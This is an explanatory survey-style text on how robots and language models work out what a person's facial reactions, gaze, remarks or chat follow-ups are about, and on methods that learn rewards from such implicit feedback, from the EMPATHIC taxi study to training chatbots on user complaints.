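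An observer's mood can also mislead the taxi. Suppose someone frowns constantly, so the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after every hit. If the taxi has hit each type once, all six rankings have the same product, so the frowning has no effect. But if it has hit three parked cars, one passenger and one roadblock, the probability that parked cars are worth $-5$ comes out at about 66 per cent. Parked cars are in fact worth $-5$, but the result would have been the same for passengers if the taxi had hit three of them instead.

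Cui and colleagues built their system to interpret reactions only as responses to objects. Every ranking available to the taxi makes one type of object good and the other two bad, so it can't infer that the observer is simply in a bad mood and everything seems worse.

### How well it worked

To test the mapping, the researchers set aside one episode from each observer and trained on the others. The rankings were significantly better than random guessing. Averaged over four training runs, the $p$-value was 0.0024 when the network had also learned to reproduce the hand-marked gestures and 0.0207 when it had not. The mapping generally did badly on observers whom the researchers had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's faces revealed very little.

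The network had already trained on two other episodes from each observer in this test. To test the system on new people, the researchers ran it live with ten observers. The taxi started with equal probabilities for all six rankings, updated them after each hit, and drove according to the ranking that was most probable at the time.

The model scored better than a random policy with 9 of the 10 observers. A taxi that hits all three types of object equally often averages zero, because $6-1-5=0$, so beating a random policy means little more than getting a positive score. Still, a taxi that ignored the observer and picked one type at random to pursue would choose passengers only a third of the time, which makes nine successes out of ten hard to explain by guessing.

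The pandemic had forced the researchers to run these sessions in their own homes, with friends as observers. They didn't pay the friends or let them practise driving first, so they had no direct way of making them care about the score. They suspect this made the results worse. It also makes the results a little more interesting, because unpaid people who happen to be watching are closer to the users that implicit feedback is supposed to come from, but friends of people who study facial reactions may not be typical. Cui, Zhang and colleagues later presented the live system on video in *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2021).

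The taxi did not necessarily learn what every object was worth. With 7 of the 10 observers, it ended up favouring rankings that led to the best driving, but it became confident with only 3 that passengers were the best objects. Even then, its ranking of the other two objects was often uncertain.

The earlier analysis of gestures had pointed to the same weakness, since single gestures barely distinguished losing $1 from losing $5. When the researchers gave recorded reactions to a taxi that started with wrong beliefs, the hardest to correct was a strong belief that roadblocks were worse than parked cars. The method is therefore better at identifying which event is good than at measuring how bad the others are. This hardly matters in Robotaxi, where a taxi that goes after passengers can avoid both roadblocks and parked cars, but it would matter for a robot that had to choose between spilling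 tea and dropping a laptop.

### Sorting cans

Cui and colleagues also tested whether a mapping trained on the taxi would work on a robot arm meant to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. They programmed eight attempts, all shorter than 20 seconds, and 14 of the 17 observers each watched seven of them. The arm earned 2 for putting a can in the bin, lost 1 for any other object, and got nothing if the bin stayed empty.

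Here the researchers expected people to react to whole actions, such as picking up a bottle and dropping it in the bin, which took longer than the mapping's window. So they gave up on predicting the value of single events and instead averaged the network's "positivity score", its estimate of whether a moment was good or bad, over each attempt. They then averaged across observers and ranked the eight attempts.

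This ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one ($p=0.034$), which is impressive for a network trained only on reactions to a cartoon taxi. But the sorting test included only eight attempts, and its observers were the same people whose faces the network had trained on. The live taxi test used new people but kept the old task. A kitchen robot would face a new task and new people at once, which neither test covered.

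Averaging over an attempt also loses what each reaction was about. The attempt with the highest score involved two objects, a red bottle and then a can. Observers may have frowned at the bottle and smiled when the arm turned to the can, or they may have enjoyed the whole attempt. Three seconds of frowning followed by three seconds of smiling can have the same average as six seconds of a blank face.

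Each attempt has several parts, which can differ in quality. For example, reaching for a bottle is a mistake, but moving away from it afterwards is right. The average can show that one attempt was better than another, which is enough for choosing between them. To improve an attempt, however, the robot has to identify which part to change.

### What the system did not have to work out

The Robotaxi results depend on conditions that made the task easier. The game supplied the time of each event, and a reaction could be about only three types of object. The observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, and their pay gave them a reason to concentrate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in ordinary settings are often busy with other tasks, so a system would also have to infer whether a reaction was relevant to the agent.

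Even in the game, someone who frowns as the taxi hits a parked car might be annoyed about the car, the bad turn that led to it, or the passenger the taxi just failed to pick up. The system always attributes the frown to the type of object. This is correct in Robotaxi because the researchers attached the rewards to objects. In the kitchen, a frown may well be about how the robot put the cup down, but a system with the same design would attribute it to the cup.

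Two studies from 2025 apply a similar design to brain signals, using a decoder instead of the reaction mapping. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* used a separate decoder for each of 12 people. The agent learned faster with nearly all of the decoders, including some that were only moderately accurate, than with sparse rewards alone. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* also found that its decoders did not need to be very accurate. This fits the taxi example, where several unclear reactions added up to a fairly clear answer. Combining reactions doesn't help when the system has attached them to the wrong event, since more of the same reactions would only make it more confident in its mistake.

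Research on faces has moved towards studying people who are doing the task themselves. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed webcam recordings of 194 people playing Space Invaders alongside a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner helped the player while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it helped only after clearing its own side. The researchers tried to predict which partner each person had preferred, if either.

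Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.50 when it used only people's answers to survey questions about the games. Adding facial reactions, gaze and head movement raised this to 0.56, and adding information about what had happened in the game raised it to 0.60. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.25. The improvement from faces may be slightly overstated, because each figure is the best of several versions and the researchers had many more versions to try once they included faces. One of the four types of classifier did worse with faces than without them.

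This is a much coarser task than ranking the objects in Robotaxi. The classifiers used summaries of a player's expressions over a whole game, so they could not have identified which of the partner's moves a player liked. In some versions, the researchers subtracted a player's expressions during the rest of the game from those during the partner's visits. The rest of the game serves as a baseline, so if a player frowns equally throughout, the frown cancels out.

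Adding game information helps, which is evidence against keeping the task out of the reaction mapping. AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) gives the example of a player who looked upset because she had lost a life, which had nothing to do with her partner. A network given only her face would have to treat that look as negative feedback. Designers may therefore have to choose between a mapping that works in many tasks and one that identifies what a reaction is about, unless they add the context in a separate step.

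The history of an interaction also seems to matter. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) collected people's reactions and deliberate feedback during a game and a photography session with robots, and found that earlier events could influence later reactions. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the sketches, where people's expressions changed as they kept using the program. Cui and colleagues' mapping doesn't take earlier events into account, so it would treat a tired frown at the tenth crash the same as a shocked one at the first.

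Candon told AIhub that learning from implicit feedback alone had proved so hard that she now combines it with explicit feedback. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) no longer takes the implicit feedback from faces, although one of the researchers had also worked on EMPATHIC. A person and a robot make a pizza together. The robot passes ingredients, and the person assembles them and can press buttons to praise or criticise the robot. The robot also learns from the person's actions, using the assumption from Jeon and colleagues' approach that people tend to choose actions with higher reward. Part of that reward depends on the person's preferences, and the robot assumes that the same preferences should guide its own behaviour. If someone always adds the cheese last, for example, the robot could learn to pass it last.

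In simulations, the robot estimated preferences better when it combined these actions with the button presses than when it used only one kind of feedback, and tests with real people showed a similar trend. An action is much easier to interpret than a frown because the robot can compare it with the other things the person could have done. But many reactions don't lead to any action. A person who dislikes where the robot has put a cup may move it, and the robot could learn from that, but they may only wince at a noise the robot made.

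## How do gaze and shared attention pick out the object?

The taxi in the EMPATHIC study had a record of what it had just hit, so it never had to work out what a reaction was about. A kitchen robot has no such record of everything a person might care about, but it can often see where the person is looking. If someone frowns while looking at a cup, the cup is a better guess than a phone they aren't looking at. The robot can infer the valence of the reaction from the face and its object from the gaze, and then has to combine the two.

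*An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, 2005) describes a model that lets Leonardo, an expressive robot at the MIT Media Lab, work out what a person's emotional reaction is about. The model has three interacting parts: one picks up a feeling from the person's face, another tracks what the person and the robot are attending to, and a memory links feelings to things.

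### Catching a feeling

The robot Leonardo learns what a facial expression means by imitating it. According to MIT Media Lab's web page *Leonardo*, the design follows experiments in which people who posed an emotional expression came to feel the emotion. When the robot copies an expression, its internal valence and arousal take the values that would normally produce that expression, so copying a frown puts it in a negative state.

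Tone of voice helps too. The programmers built in the robot's responses to certain tones, such as soothing ones, and the robot can classify speech using features as simple as average pitch. After enough practice, it associates the face it sees with the state it is in.

At this point, Leonardo has only caught a mood, so a robot that stopped here would have made the general reading.

### Counting looks

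To find the referent, Leonardo tracks what it is looking at, what the person is looking at, and what they are communicating about. It estimates the person's gaze from the direction of their head. Leonardo itself looks at whatever has the highest salience. Salience is a weighted sum that covers an object's closeness, colour and movement, the robot's current goals, and whether the person is looking at the object, pointing at it or talking about it.

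The system keeps a running vote count for each object and takes the object with the most votes as the referent. At each time step, an object gains $x$ votes if the person or the robot is looking at it. It loses $y$ votes if it is not in focus, and another $z$ if a different object is in focus. The researchers chose $x$, $y$ and $z$ by experiment.

Suppose $x=3$, $y=1$ and $z=1$, and the robot looks wherever the person looks. The person glances at a plate, studies a cup, then looks up at the robot and frowns, and the robot looks back at their face:

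| Person looks at | Time steps | Votes for cup | Votes for plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 2 | −4 | +6 |
| Cup | 4 | +12 | −8 |
| Robot | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | −5 |

The cup has more votes than the plate, so the robot stores the negative valence with the cup and leaves the plate's value unchanged. When the person looks at the robot, both objects lose the same number of votes, so the cup still has more. The robot has to look at the person's face to see the frown, so if it attached the frown to whatever it was looking at, it would store the negative valence with the face.

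With these assumptions, the cup's lead is always

$$V_{\text{cup}}-V_{\text{plate}}=(x+y+z)(n_{\text{cup}}-n_{\text{plate}})$$

where $V$ is an object's total and $n$ is the number of steps the person spent looking at it. The order of the looks makes no difference, which is a problem. Someone who has looked at the cup for 100 steps while drinking, and then notices that the plate is dirty, would have to stare at the plate for more than 100 steps before the robot blamed it.

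A designer could stop the totals from falling below zero. The cup would then have 300 votes and the plate none, and the plate would catch up after 60 steps. Raising $z$ to 19 cuts this to about 13 steps, because the cup loses 20 votes at each step. Raising $y$ would be just as fast, but the cup would lose its votes almost as soon as the person looked up at the robot, which may be why the rule has two separate penalties. But with a large $z$, one glance at a ringing phone would erase the votes from six steps of looking at the cup.

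Where the robot looks also counts. If the phone's flashing screen catches its attention while the person is looking at the cup, both objects gain $x$ and lose $z$, and the vote can't distinguish between them. The vote also includes only objects, not actions, so if the person is annoyed at how loudly the robot put the cup down, the cup will probably win.

### A robot with no model of the person

Leonardo represents the person's attention separately from its own. A group in France has tried to do without this separate representation. *Autonomous Development of Social Referencing Skills* (Boucenna, Gaussier and colleagues, 2010) covers social referencing, and *Development of joint attention and social referencing* (Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister, 2011) adds joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing. The researchers argue that both skills, along with recognising facial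 expressions, can emerge from a simple system that links sensations to movements. Their robot learns "without knowing that the other is an agent", provided that the person resonates emotionally with the robot's head.

If resonating means that the person's face tends to match the robot's, it would help because the robot would usually see a smile when it was already in a positive state. Simple association could then connect the two. Unlike with Leonardo, the person does the matching here rather than the robot. *Development of first social referencing skills* also argues that the underlying system need not be dedicated to social interaction.

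The two designs could attach the same smile to different objects. A purely associative learner links a smile to whatever it is sensing at the time. This gives the right answer when joint attention has the robot and the person attending to the same object. But if the robot is looking at the plate when the person smiles at the cup, it links the smile to the plate. Leonardo's vote can still favour the cup, as long as the person has looked at it for long enough.

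In their abstracts, both groups report that their robots can do social referencing, but they give no success rate and mention no distractor. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence that such a robot can be built than that it picks out the right object. A robot that avoids the only toy on the table after a frown may have picked up a negative mood without linking it to the toy, and the same is true of an infant.

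### Tests with more than one object

Work with the robot Leonardo on a related problem is better documented. *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* (Breazeal, 2009) describes a study of 36 pairs of people using 24 foam blocks in four colours and six shapes. In each pair, one person knew what figure to build, and the other had to teach them a secret rule without speaking, such as using only red and blue blocks.

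The teachers nodded, shook their heads, pointed, and looked back and forth between the learner and a block. But mostly they moved the blocks, pushing good ones towards the learner and bad ones away.

The researchers then put Leonardo in the learner's place and programmed it to watch for these movements. It tracked the odds that each colour and each shape was good. If a teacher moved a green triangle away, the odds fell for both green and triangles. If the teacher then moved a red triangle closer, the odds rose for both red and triangles. If both cues are equally strong, the odds for triangles return to where they started, while the odds for green are lower and those for red are higher. With 18 teachers, Leonardo learned the rule in 33 of 36 interactions.

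This test had many distractors, and a robot that registered only a general improvement or decline could not have passed it. However, the teachers picked out the referent by hand, and the robot took the valence from the direction of the movement rather than from anyone's face.

Another of Breazeal's experiments concerned what the teacher could see. A teacher put pegs into all the blocks with holes except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher but not from the learner. People who watched the teacher tended to infer that the rule was to fill every hole, while those who saw only pictures of the blocks tended to infer that it was to fill every hole except the blue block's. In simulation, Leonardo's software made the first inference when it accounted for the teacher's viewpoint and the second when it did not.

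The same calculation could help identify what a frown is about. Before it counts the person's looks, a robot could apply the useful half of Kenny's test by ruling out objects that the person can't see and doesn't know about.

### Looking as an instruction

Recent systems can find a target from gaze quite accurately, but they use gaze to interpret instructions and not emotional reactions. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2Act*, gave a humanoid robot generic commands such as "pick up the outlined object" and let the user's gaze determine which object to outline. The user wears eye-tracking glasses and says a keyword while looking at the target. Software then finds the object under the user's gaze in the glasses' image and matches it to one in the robot's own camera image:

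$$m=\arg\max_k\,\cos(f_{\text{ref}},f_k)$$

Here $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a list of numbers describing the appearance of the object the user looked at, and $f_k$ describes the $k$th object in the robot's view. The cosine measures how similar the two descriptions are, and the robot selects the closest match.

In ten tasks with distractors, the robot using gaze went for the intended object in 93.0 per cent of trials. Without gaze, the same robot model did so in 33.6 per cent, even with the most specific description available. The better of two methods that first located the described object reached 68.0 per cent. For parts of objects, such as the handle or neck of a hammer, gaze indicated the right target 80.4 per cent of the time. Identifying parts is closer to what a robot would need to tell a complaint about a chip in a cup from one about the whole cup. When users changed their target after the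 robot had started moving, it succeeded in only 14 of 30 trials.

Because the system matches objects by appearance, it would presumably struggle to tell two identical cups apart, even though the user's gaze distinguishes them. The robot also relies on the keyword to identify which look matters, but people don't give a keyword when they frown.

The system in *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does not use the keyword. It records what the user sees, says and looks at, and a vision-language model (which processes both images and text) reviews each stretch of the recording. For every request it finds, the model writes an instruction and selects the frame that shows the target most clearly. In one task, the user pointed at three of six muffins in turn while asking for "this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin".

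Across three tasks, the robot completed an average of 75.9 per cent of the steps but completed every step in only 48.6 per cent of trials. The second figure is lower partly because one failed step fails the whole trial. If each of three requests independently succeeds 76 per cent of the time, all three succeed only about 44 per cent of the time. On average, misreading the user caused more failures than the robot's movements did. The systems that used only the spoken request succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time.

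People tended to look at a muffin before they said "this", and were often looking at the next one by the time they said it. An older method that chose the object the user was looking at during the word therefore often picked the wrong muffin. Where a person looks while frowning may be an even worse guide, since the typical lag in the EMPATHIC recordings would give the eyes plenty of time to move. The robot would have to look up where the person was looking earlier, which again requires estimating the delay.

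Lee and colleagues also asked users to check text messages between requests. The older method's success rate fell from 22.9 to 12.5 per cent, while EDITH's did not. This is encouraging for use in a kitchen where people also look at their phones, but the users were still making requests aloud, which helped to show which looks were relevant.

In another test, the researchers replaced the user's view with the robot's, and success fell by 41.7 percentage points. From the robot's position, it was unclear which muffin the user was pointing at. Leonardo also had to judge the person's attention from outside, using the head instead of the eyes, so its estimates were probably much rougher than those of a system with glasses.

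People who ask a robot for a muffin will look and point to help it find the right one, but when they wince, they are usually not trying to help it find anything.

### Joining gaze to valence

Neither Gaze2Act nor EDITH estimates whether the user is pleased. In *Social Referencing Disambiguation with Robot Mental Imagery for Domestic Service Robots*, Fan, Jouaiti and colleagues (2025) validated a social referencing system in an object selection task. A designer could also try adding a face reader to a gaze system, but the combined system would be subject to errors from both. If a robot found the right object 93 per cent of the time and correctly judged whether the reaction was positive or negative 66 per cent of the time, as Li and colleagues' network did for the control group, it would get both right in about 61 per cent of cases if the two kinds of error were independent.

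The errors may well not be independent, because where people look could depend on how they feel. People may look away from something that disgusts them. Suppose someone spends 80 per cent of the time looking at an object that pleases them, but only 30 per cent looking at one that disgusts them, and the rest looking at the other object on the table. If the cup and the plate are equally likely to be the referent, a smile with a glance at the cup gives

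$$P(\text{cup})=\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2}=0.8$$

With a look of disgust, the same glance gives the cup a probability of $0.3/(0.3+0.7)=0.3$, so the plate is the better guess. Leonardo's vote counts all glances the same way and would choose the cup both times. Other people stare at whatever annoys them. If half of all users spend 70 per cent of the time looking at the object that annoys them and the other half spend 30 per cent, a single glance is no evidence until the robot has learned which kind of person it is dealing with.

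Gaze alone can also suggest valence. Manzi (2026) found in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* that preschool children tend to assume people like what they are looking at. The children's own preferences do not seem to change, according to Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots*, so they apparently treat the look as a sign of the other person's taste. A robot that made the same assumption would often be right when someone looks at a muffin, but it would also conclude that someone examining a crack in a cup liked the cup.

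Looks at the robot are also hard to interpret. A person annoyed by a loud clatter may look at the cup, then up at the robot, and frown, but so may a person who dislikes the cup. Eye contact does not show which of the two is the cause, because people seek it for other reasons. In Breazeal's studies, for example, people teaching Leonardo to use a control panel waited for it to look back at them before giving the next cue. To separate the two complaints, the robot could put the same cup down quietly and see whether the person still frowned.

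Gaze is least useful when the object of the reaction is in the past or somewhere else. Ellis's wartime leader is presumably looking at his secretary as he shouts. If he is angry at his generals, who are not in the room, a robot would learn more from his words than from his gaze.

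## How do words show what praise or blame is about?

A person who says "that cup is chipped" tells the robot what the complaint is about. Words can also refer to things that nobody in the room can see, including events that never happened, such as the robot using the tray it should have used. But people often say only "good job" or "that's wrong", which tells the robot little more about what they are reacting to than a smile or a frown would.

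In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners that can use both kinds of remark. Their method splits each remark into a sentiment (a number for how positive or negative it is) and a target (the set of features it concerns). The learner then looks for a reward function that would explain the person's feeling about that target.

### Three kinds of target

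The model assumes that the sentiment $\zeta$ of a remark follows

$$\zeta\sim\mathcal N(\mathbf f^\top w,\;\sigma^2)$$

where $w$ holds the value of each feature to the person, and $\mathbf f$ lists how much of each feature the remark targets. The learner expects the sentiment to equal the total value of the target, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

The learner fills in $\mathbf f$ differently for each kind of remark. Sumers and colleagues took three kinds from research on how teachers give feedback. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", is about what the learner just did. Imperative feedback, such as "you should have gone to the living room", is about something the learner could have done instead. Descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", is about a feature that the remark names.

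Suppose a robot has collected two squares and a circle, and has ignored three triangles in the top left corner:

| Remark | Kind | Squares | Circles | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Evaluative | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Squares are valuable" | Descriptive | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The imperative remark gives the robot evidence about triangles, a shape it has never collected. But the model treats "better" as plain praise for the triangles. If the triangles were slightly bad and the other objects were terrible, the remark would be true, but the robot would wrongly learn that triangles are good.

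### The same praise with different targets

Suppose the robot starts by assuming that squares and circles are each worth 0, with a variance of 1, and that the noise variance is also 1. After one remark, its best estimate of the weights is

$$\hat w=\frac{\zeta}{\mathbf f^\top\mathbf f+1}\,\mathbf f$$

If the teacher says "good job" with a sentiment of $+3$, then $\mathbf f=(2,1)$ and $\mathbf f^\top\mathbf f=5$. The new estimate is $\tfrac{3}{6}(2,1)$, so the value for squares rises to 1 and the value for circles rises to 0.5. If the teacher instead directs the same $+3$ at squares alone, then $\mathbf f=(1,0)$, so the value for squares rises to 1.5 and the value for circles stays at 0.

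As in the cup-and-plate problem, "good job" doesn't identify which object earned the praise, so the robot divides the praise according to how many of each object it collected. A later remark can then change this division. If the teacher adds "circles are bad", scored at $-3$, the robot's estimate for circles falls to about $-1.09$ and its estimate for squares rises to about 1.64, although nobody mentioned squares. Squares rise because the teacher had praised the whole collection, so if the circle was bad, the squares must have been better than the robot thought.

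Sumers and colleagues made their learners respond much more strongly to feedback, with a starting variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5. Praise of $+3$ for squares alone would then move the estimated value of squares to 2.9. They also scaled each $\mathbf f$ so that its entries added up to 1, to give all kinds of feedback equal weight. An odd side effect in the example is that "good job" now raises the estimate for squares to about 3.5, more than praising squares by name does. Scaling turns the total into an average, and with circles at only 1.7, squares have to be above 3 to bring the average up to about 3.

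### Teaching by text message

To see how people give this feedback, Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs online. In each of ten rounds, one person had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth. The other person, who could see the shapes' values, then sent feedback by chat. Colour determined whether an object was good or bad, and shape determined how good or bad it was, but the researchers varied which colours and shapes were valuable.

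This produced 1,040 messages. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive in 34 per cent and imperative in 6 per cent (some rounds had more than one kind). Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Most rounds therefore included evaluative feedback, which has the least specific target, perhaps because a learner who is doing well doesn't need much explanation.

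Some learners ignored their teachers, who got frustrated and said so. The method has no good way to handle these complaints, since it represents all three kinds of target as features of the objects. If it classified "you're not listening" as evaluative, it would count the remark against whatever shapes the learner had just picked up.

The researchers then built three artificial learners:

- The literal learner used a trained classifier to identify the kind of feedback, a standard tool to score its sentiment, and word lists to find colours, shapes and corners.
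- The pragmatic learner added two assumptions about conversation. It treated a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowered the value of every feature that a remark did not target.
- The neural learner was a small network trained on the human games to predict the rewards directly from the teacher's words and the objects collected.

They recruited another 148 people and paired each with one of these learners. The scores are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

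| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human, from the earlier games | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did significantly better than the literal one, and nearly as well as people, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The literal and neural learners performed too similarly to tell which was better.

The extra assumptions helped most with descriptions. When the researchers gave the learners only descriptive feedback from the recorded games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. The teachers apparently mentioned the features that mattered, so the features they left out were informative too.

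The pragmatic learner's success complicates the idea of an object-directed reading, which changes only the value of the referent. When someone praises squares, this learner also lowers the value of circles, and it plays better as a result. The inference helps in this game because the learner has to choose among a few kinds of object and the teacher is trying to help it choose. But a kitchen robot would be making a mistake if it lowered the value of every plate because someone had admired a cup.

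The neural learner had trouble with negative descriptions, such as "yellow is bad", which were rare in its training data. It may have learned that teachers usually name things they want the learner to collect. It would then correctly identify yellow as the subject but treat it as good.

### The user's next message

People who use chatbots also give feedback in words, often without meaning to teach anything. They thank the chatbot, complain, or ask again. Early systems took the obvious approach of crediting or blaming the reply the person had just read. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) proposed using the user's sentiment as an immediate reward. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) judged a chatbot's turn by how the person responded, including whether they answered, how much they wrote and whether they expressed joy. In *Retrospective Learning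 from Interactions* (2024), the model itself classified the person's next utterance as positive, neutral or negative feedback on its previous action.

*ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) proposes Adaptive Reward-Following, which also works turn by turn. A small language model reads the user's follow-up and estimates the probabilities that it is positive, neutral or negative. The score for the previous prompt and reply is the positive probability minus the negative one. These scores train a second model to judge replies without waiting for a reaction, and that model's judgements train the chatbot.

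The training step then adds up the scores over the conversation:

$$S_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\gamma^{\,j-1}s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score for reply $j$ and Zhang sets $\gamma$ to 0.99. Suppose a reply that scores 0.8 comes before one that scores $-0.6$. The total for the second reply is $0.8-0.99\times0.6$, or about 0.21, so it is positive even though the user disliked that reply. The method compares this total with the total for stored replies, which removes the credit carried over from the first reply only if the stored conversation started equally well. Within a reply, Zhang averages over all the tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model generates), so the score applies to all of them alike.

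There is little evidence that a turn is the right unit. The model that scores follow-ups was 70 to 76 per cent accurate on emotion datasets, but these contain text such as tweets and everyday conversations. Grief and sadness are labelled negative in these datasets, so a user who responds to a helpful answer by mentioning a death in the family could lower the answer's score. The model's only input is the follow-up, so it can't distinguish sadness about the reply from sadness about something else.

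Zhang also did not use real reactions to build the training comparisons. The praise and blame were set phrases, such as "Great! You gave a correct answer", which already make it clear what they are about. The trained chatbots scored 3.3 per cent higher on average than those trained with one standard method and 7.6 per cent higher than those trained with another, but the scores came from the same automatic scorer that guided the training. Zhang acknowledges the lack of human evaluation.

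### Blaming the whole reply

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, start from the observation that users complain more often than they praise. In their data, which came from real conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-4 had labelled about 12 per cent of conversations as containing dissatisfaction and 5 per cent as containing satisfaction. DRIFT takes the reply that came before a dissatisfied message and treats all of it as a rejected answer. The model being trained then writes a new answer, with the complaint in view and an instruction to improve, and this becomes the chosen answer. Training minimises

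$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen answer is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy used for comparison, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

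Suppose a user asks for a recipe for four people, gets a good recipe for two, and writes "I said four". Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, DRIFT lowers the probability of the correct oven temperature as much as that of the wrong quantities. But if the model's new recipe has the same oven temperature, training also raises the probability of that temperature, and the two effects partly cancel. Comparing the two recipes can therefore narrow the blame to what differs between them. This works less well if the model rewrites the whole recipe, because almost everything then differs.

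DRIFT improved the models. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and its win rate on another test rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent. But two of Wang and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the gains came from learning what users were complaining about.

They also trained on a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, with no user reactions. The WildBench score of a model with 14 billion parameters rose from 55.1 to 59.3 with this data and to 58.3 with the real complaints. In a separate test on the smaller model, hiding the complaint when generating the new answer lowered the WildBench score from 51.7 to 51.0. What the users wrote seems to have added very little. The complaints still determined which answers to reject, but the study did not compare these with answers picked at random, or test whether blaming part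 of an answer would work better than blaming all of it.

### Blaming single words

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up to assign credit to each token. They show the model the user's next message, then ask how likely it would have been to write each token of its original reply. The credit for the $i$th token is

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

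where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the token without the follow-up, and $q_i$ is the probability that it gives the same token with the follow-up in view. Both take the earlier part of the reply as given. Tokens that become less likely in hindsight get negative credit.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only yes or no. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.03. "YES" then gets a credit of about $+0.25$ and the comma about $-3.0$. A method that scored the complaint's sentiment and applied it to the whole reply would have penalized the correct answer along with the unwanted explanation.

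This approach needs no feature list or separate sentiment score, because the model's understanding of the complaint determines the target. A misunderstanding therefore affects training directly. If the model takes "I said four" to mean four ingredients, it will attribute the complaint to the wrong words.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one test but lost 1.2 on a test of mathematics and coding. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't directly test whether it assigns blame to the words users were reacting to.

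Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, provide more direct evidence that the target matters. They used a similar method but varied the feedback, and a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step produced results 5.27 points better than a correct solution did. The critique changed the probabilities only where the reasoning had failed, whereas the solution changed them for every token, including correct ones, because it was worded differently. The rewritten recipe has the same problem. But the critique came from another model, and few annoyed users go through an answer line by line. *Text2Grad* (2025) also uses a model for this, training it to write a critique and mark which spans of the answer are good or bad.

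### How noisy the feedback is

All of these systems need follow-ups that contain a usable reaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled each message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, especially late in long conversations, and mostly negative. But when they asked GPT-4o-mini to find it, it detected only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged had none.

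Praise could be misleading even when it was easy to recognise. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Training on this praise could make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

They also tested whether it helps to use what a complaint says, and not only the fact that the user complained. A stronger model rewrote the disliked replies, either after seeing the complaint or from the original request alone, and the researchers trained smaller models on the results. Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on short, simple questions but hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

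Liu and colleagues assume that feedback is always about the latest reply, but acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. DRIFT and Adaptive Reward-Following make the same assumption. If someone writes "actually, the first version was better", both could penalise the latest reply, but neither can credit the first one.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well different methods could tell from a user's next message whether the user had disliked the previous reply. The users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The researchers scored each method by its precision, the share of flagged messages that followed a disliked reply, averaged over different levels of strictness. Guessing would score 17.8 per cent, while GPT-5.1 scored about 26 per cent and the best methods about 33 per cent. The dataset has only 824 messages, and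 some may contain no reaction to detect, since a person can dislike a reply and move on without mentioning it.

Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's reply as well lowered its score to about 20 per cent. In one case, a user followed an explanation with an unrelated line of code, and the GPT-based methods apparently mistook the change of subject for annoyance. A new error message pasted in by a programmer is similarly ambiguous. Under the labelling rules in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), an error counts as dissatisfaction if the assistant's last suggestion directly caused it, but an error pasted without comment is treated as impossible to judge. The labeller therefore has to work out what caused the error before deciding whether the user was complaining.

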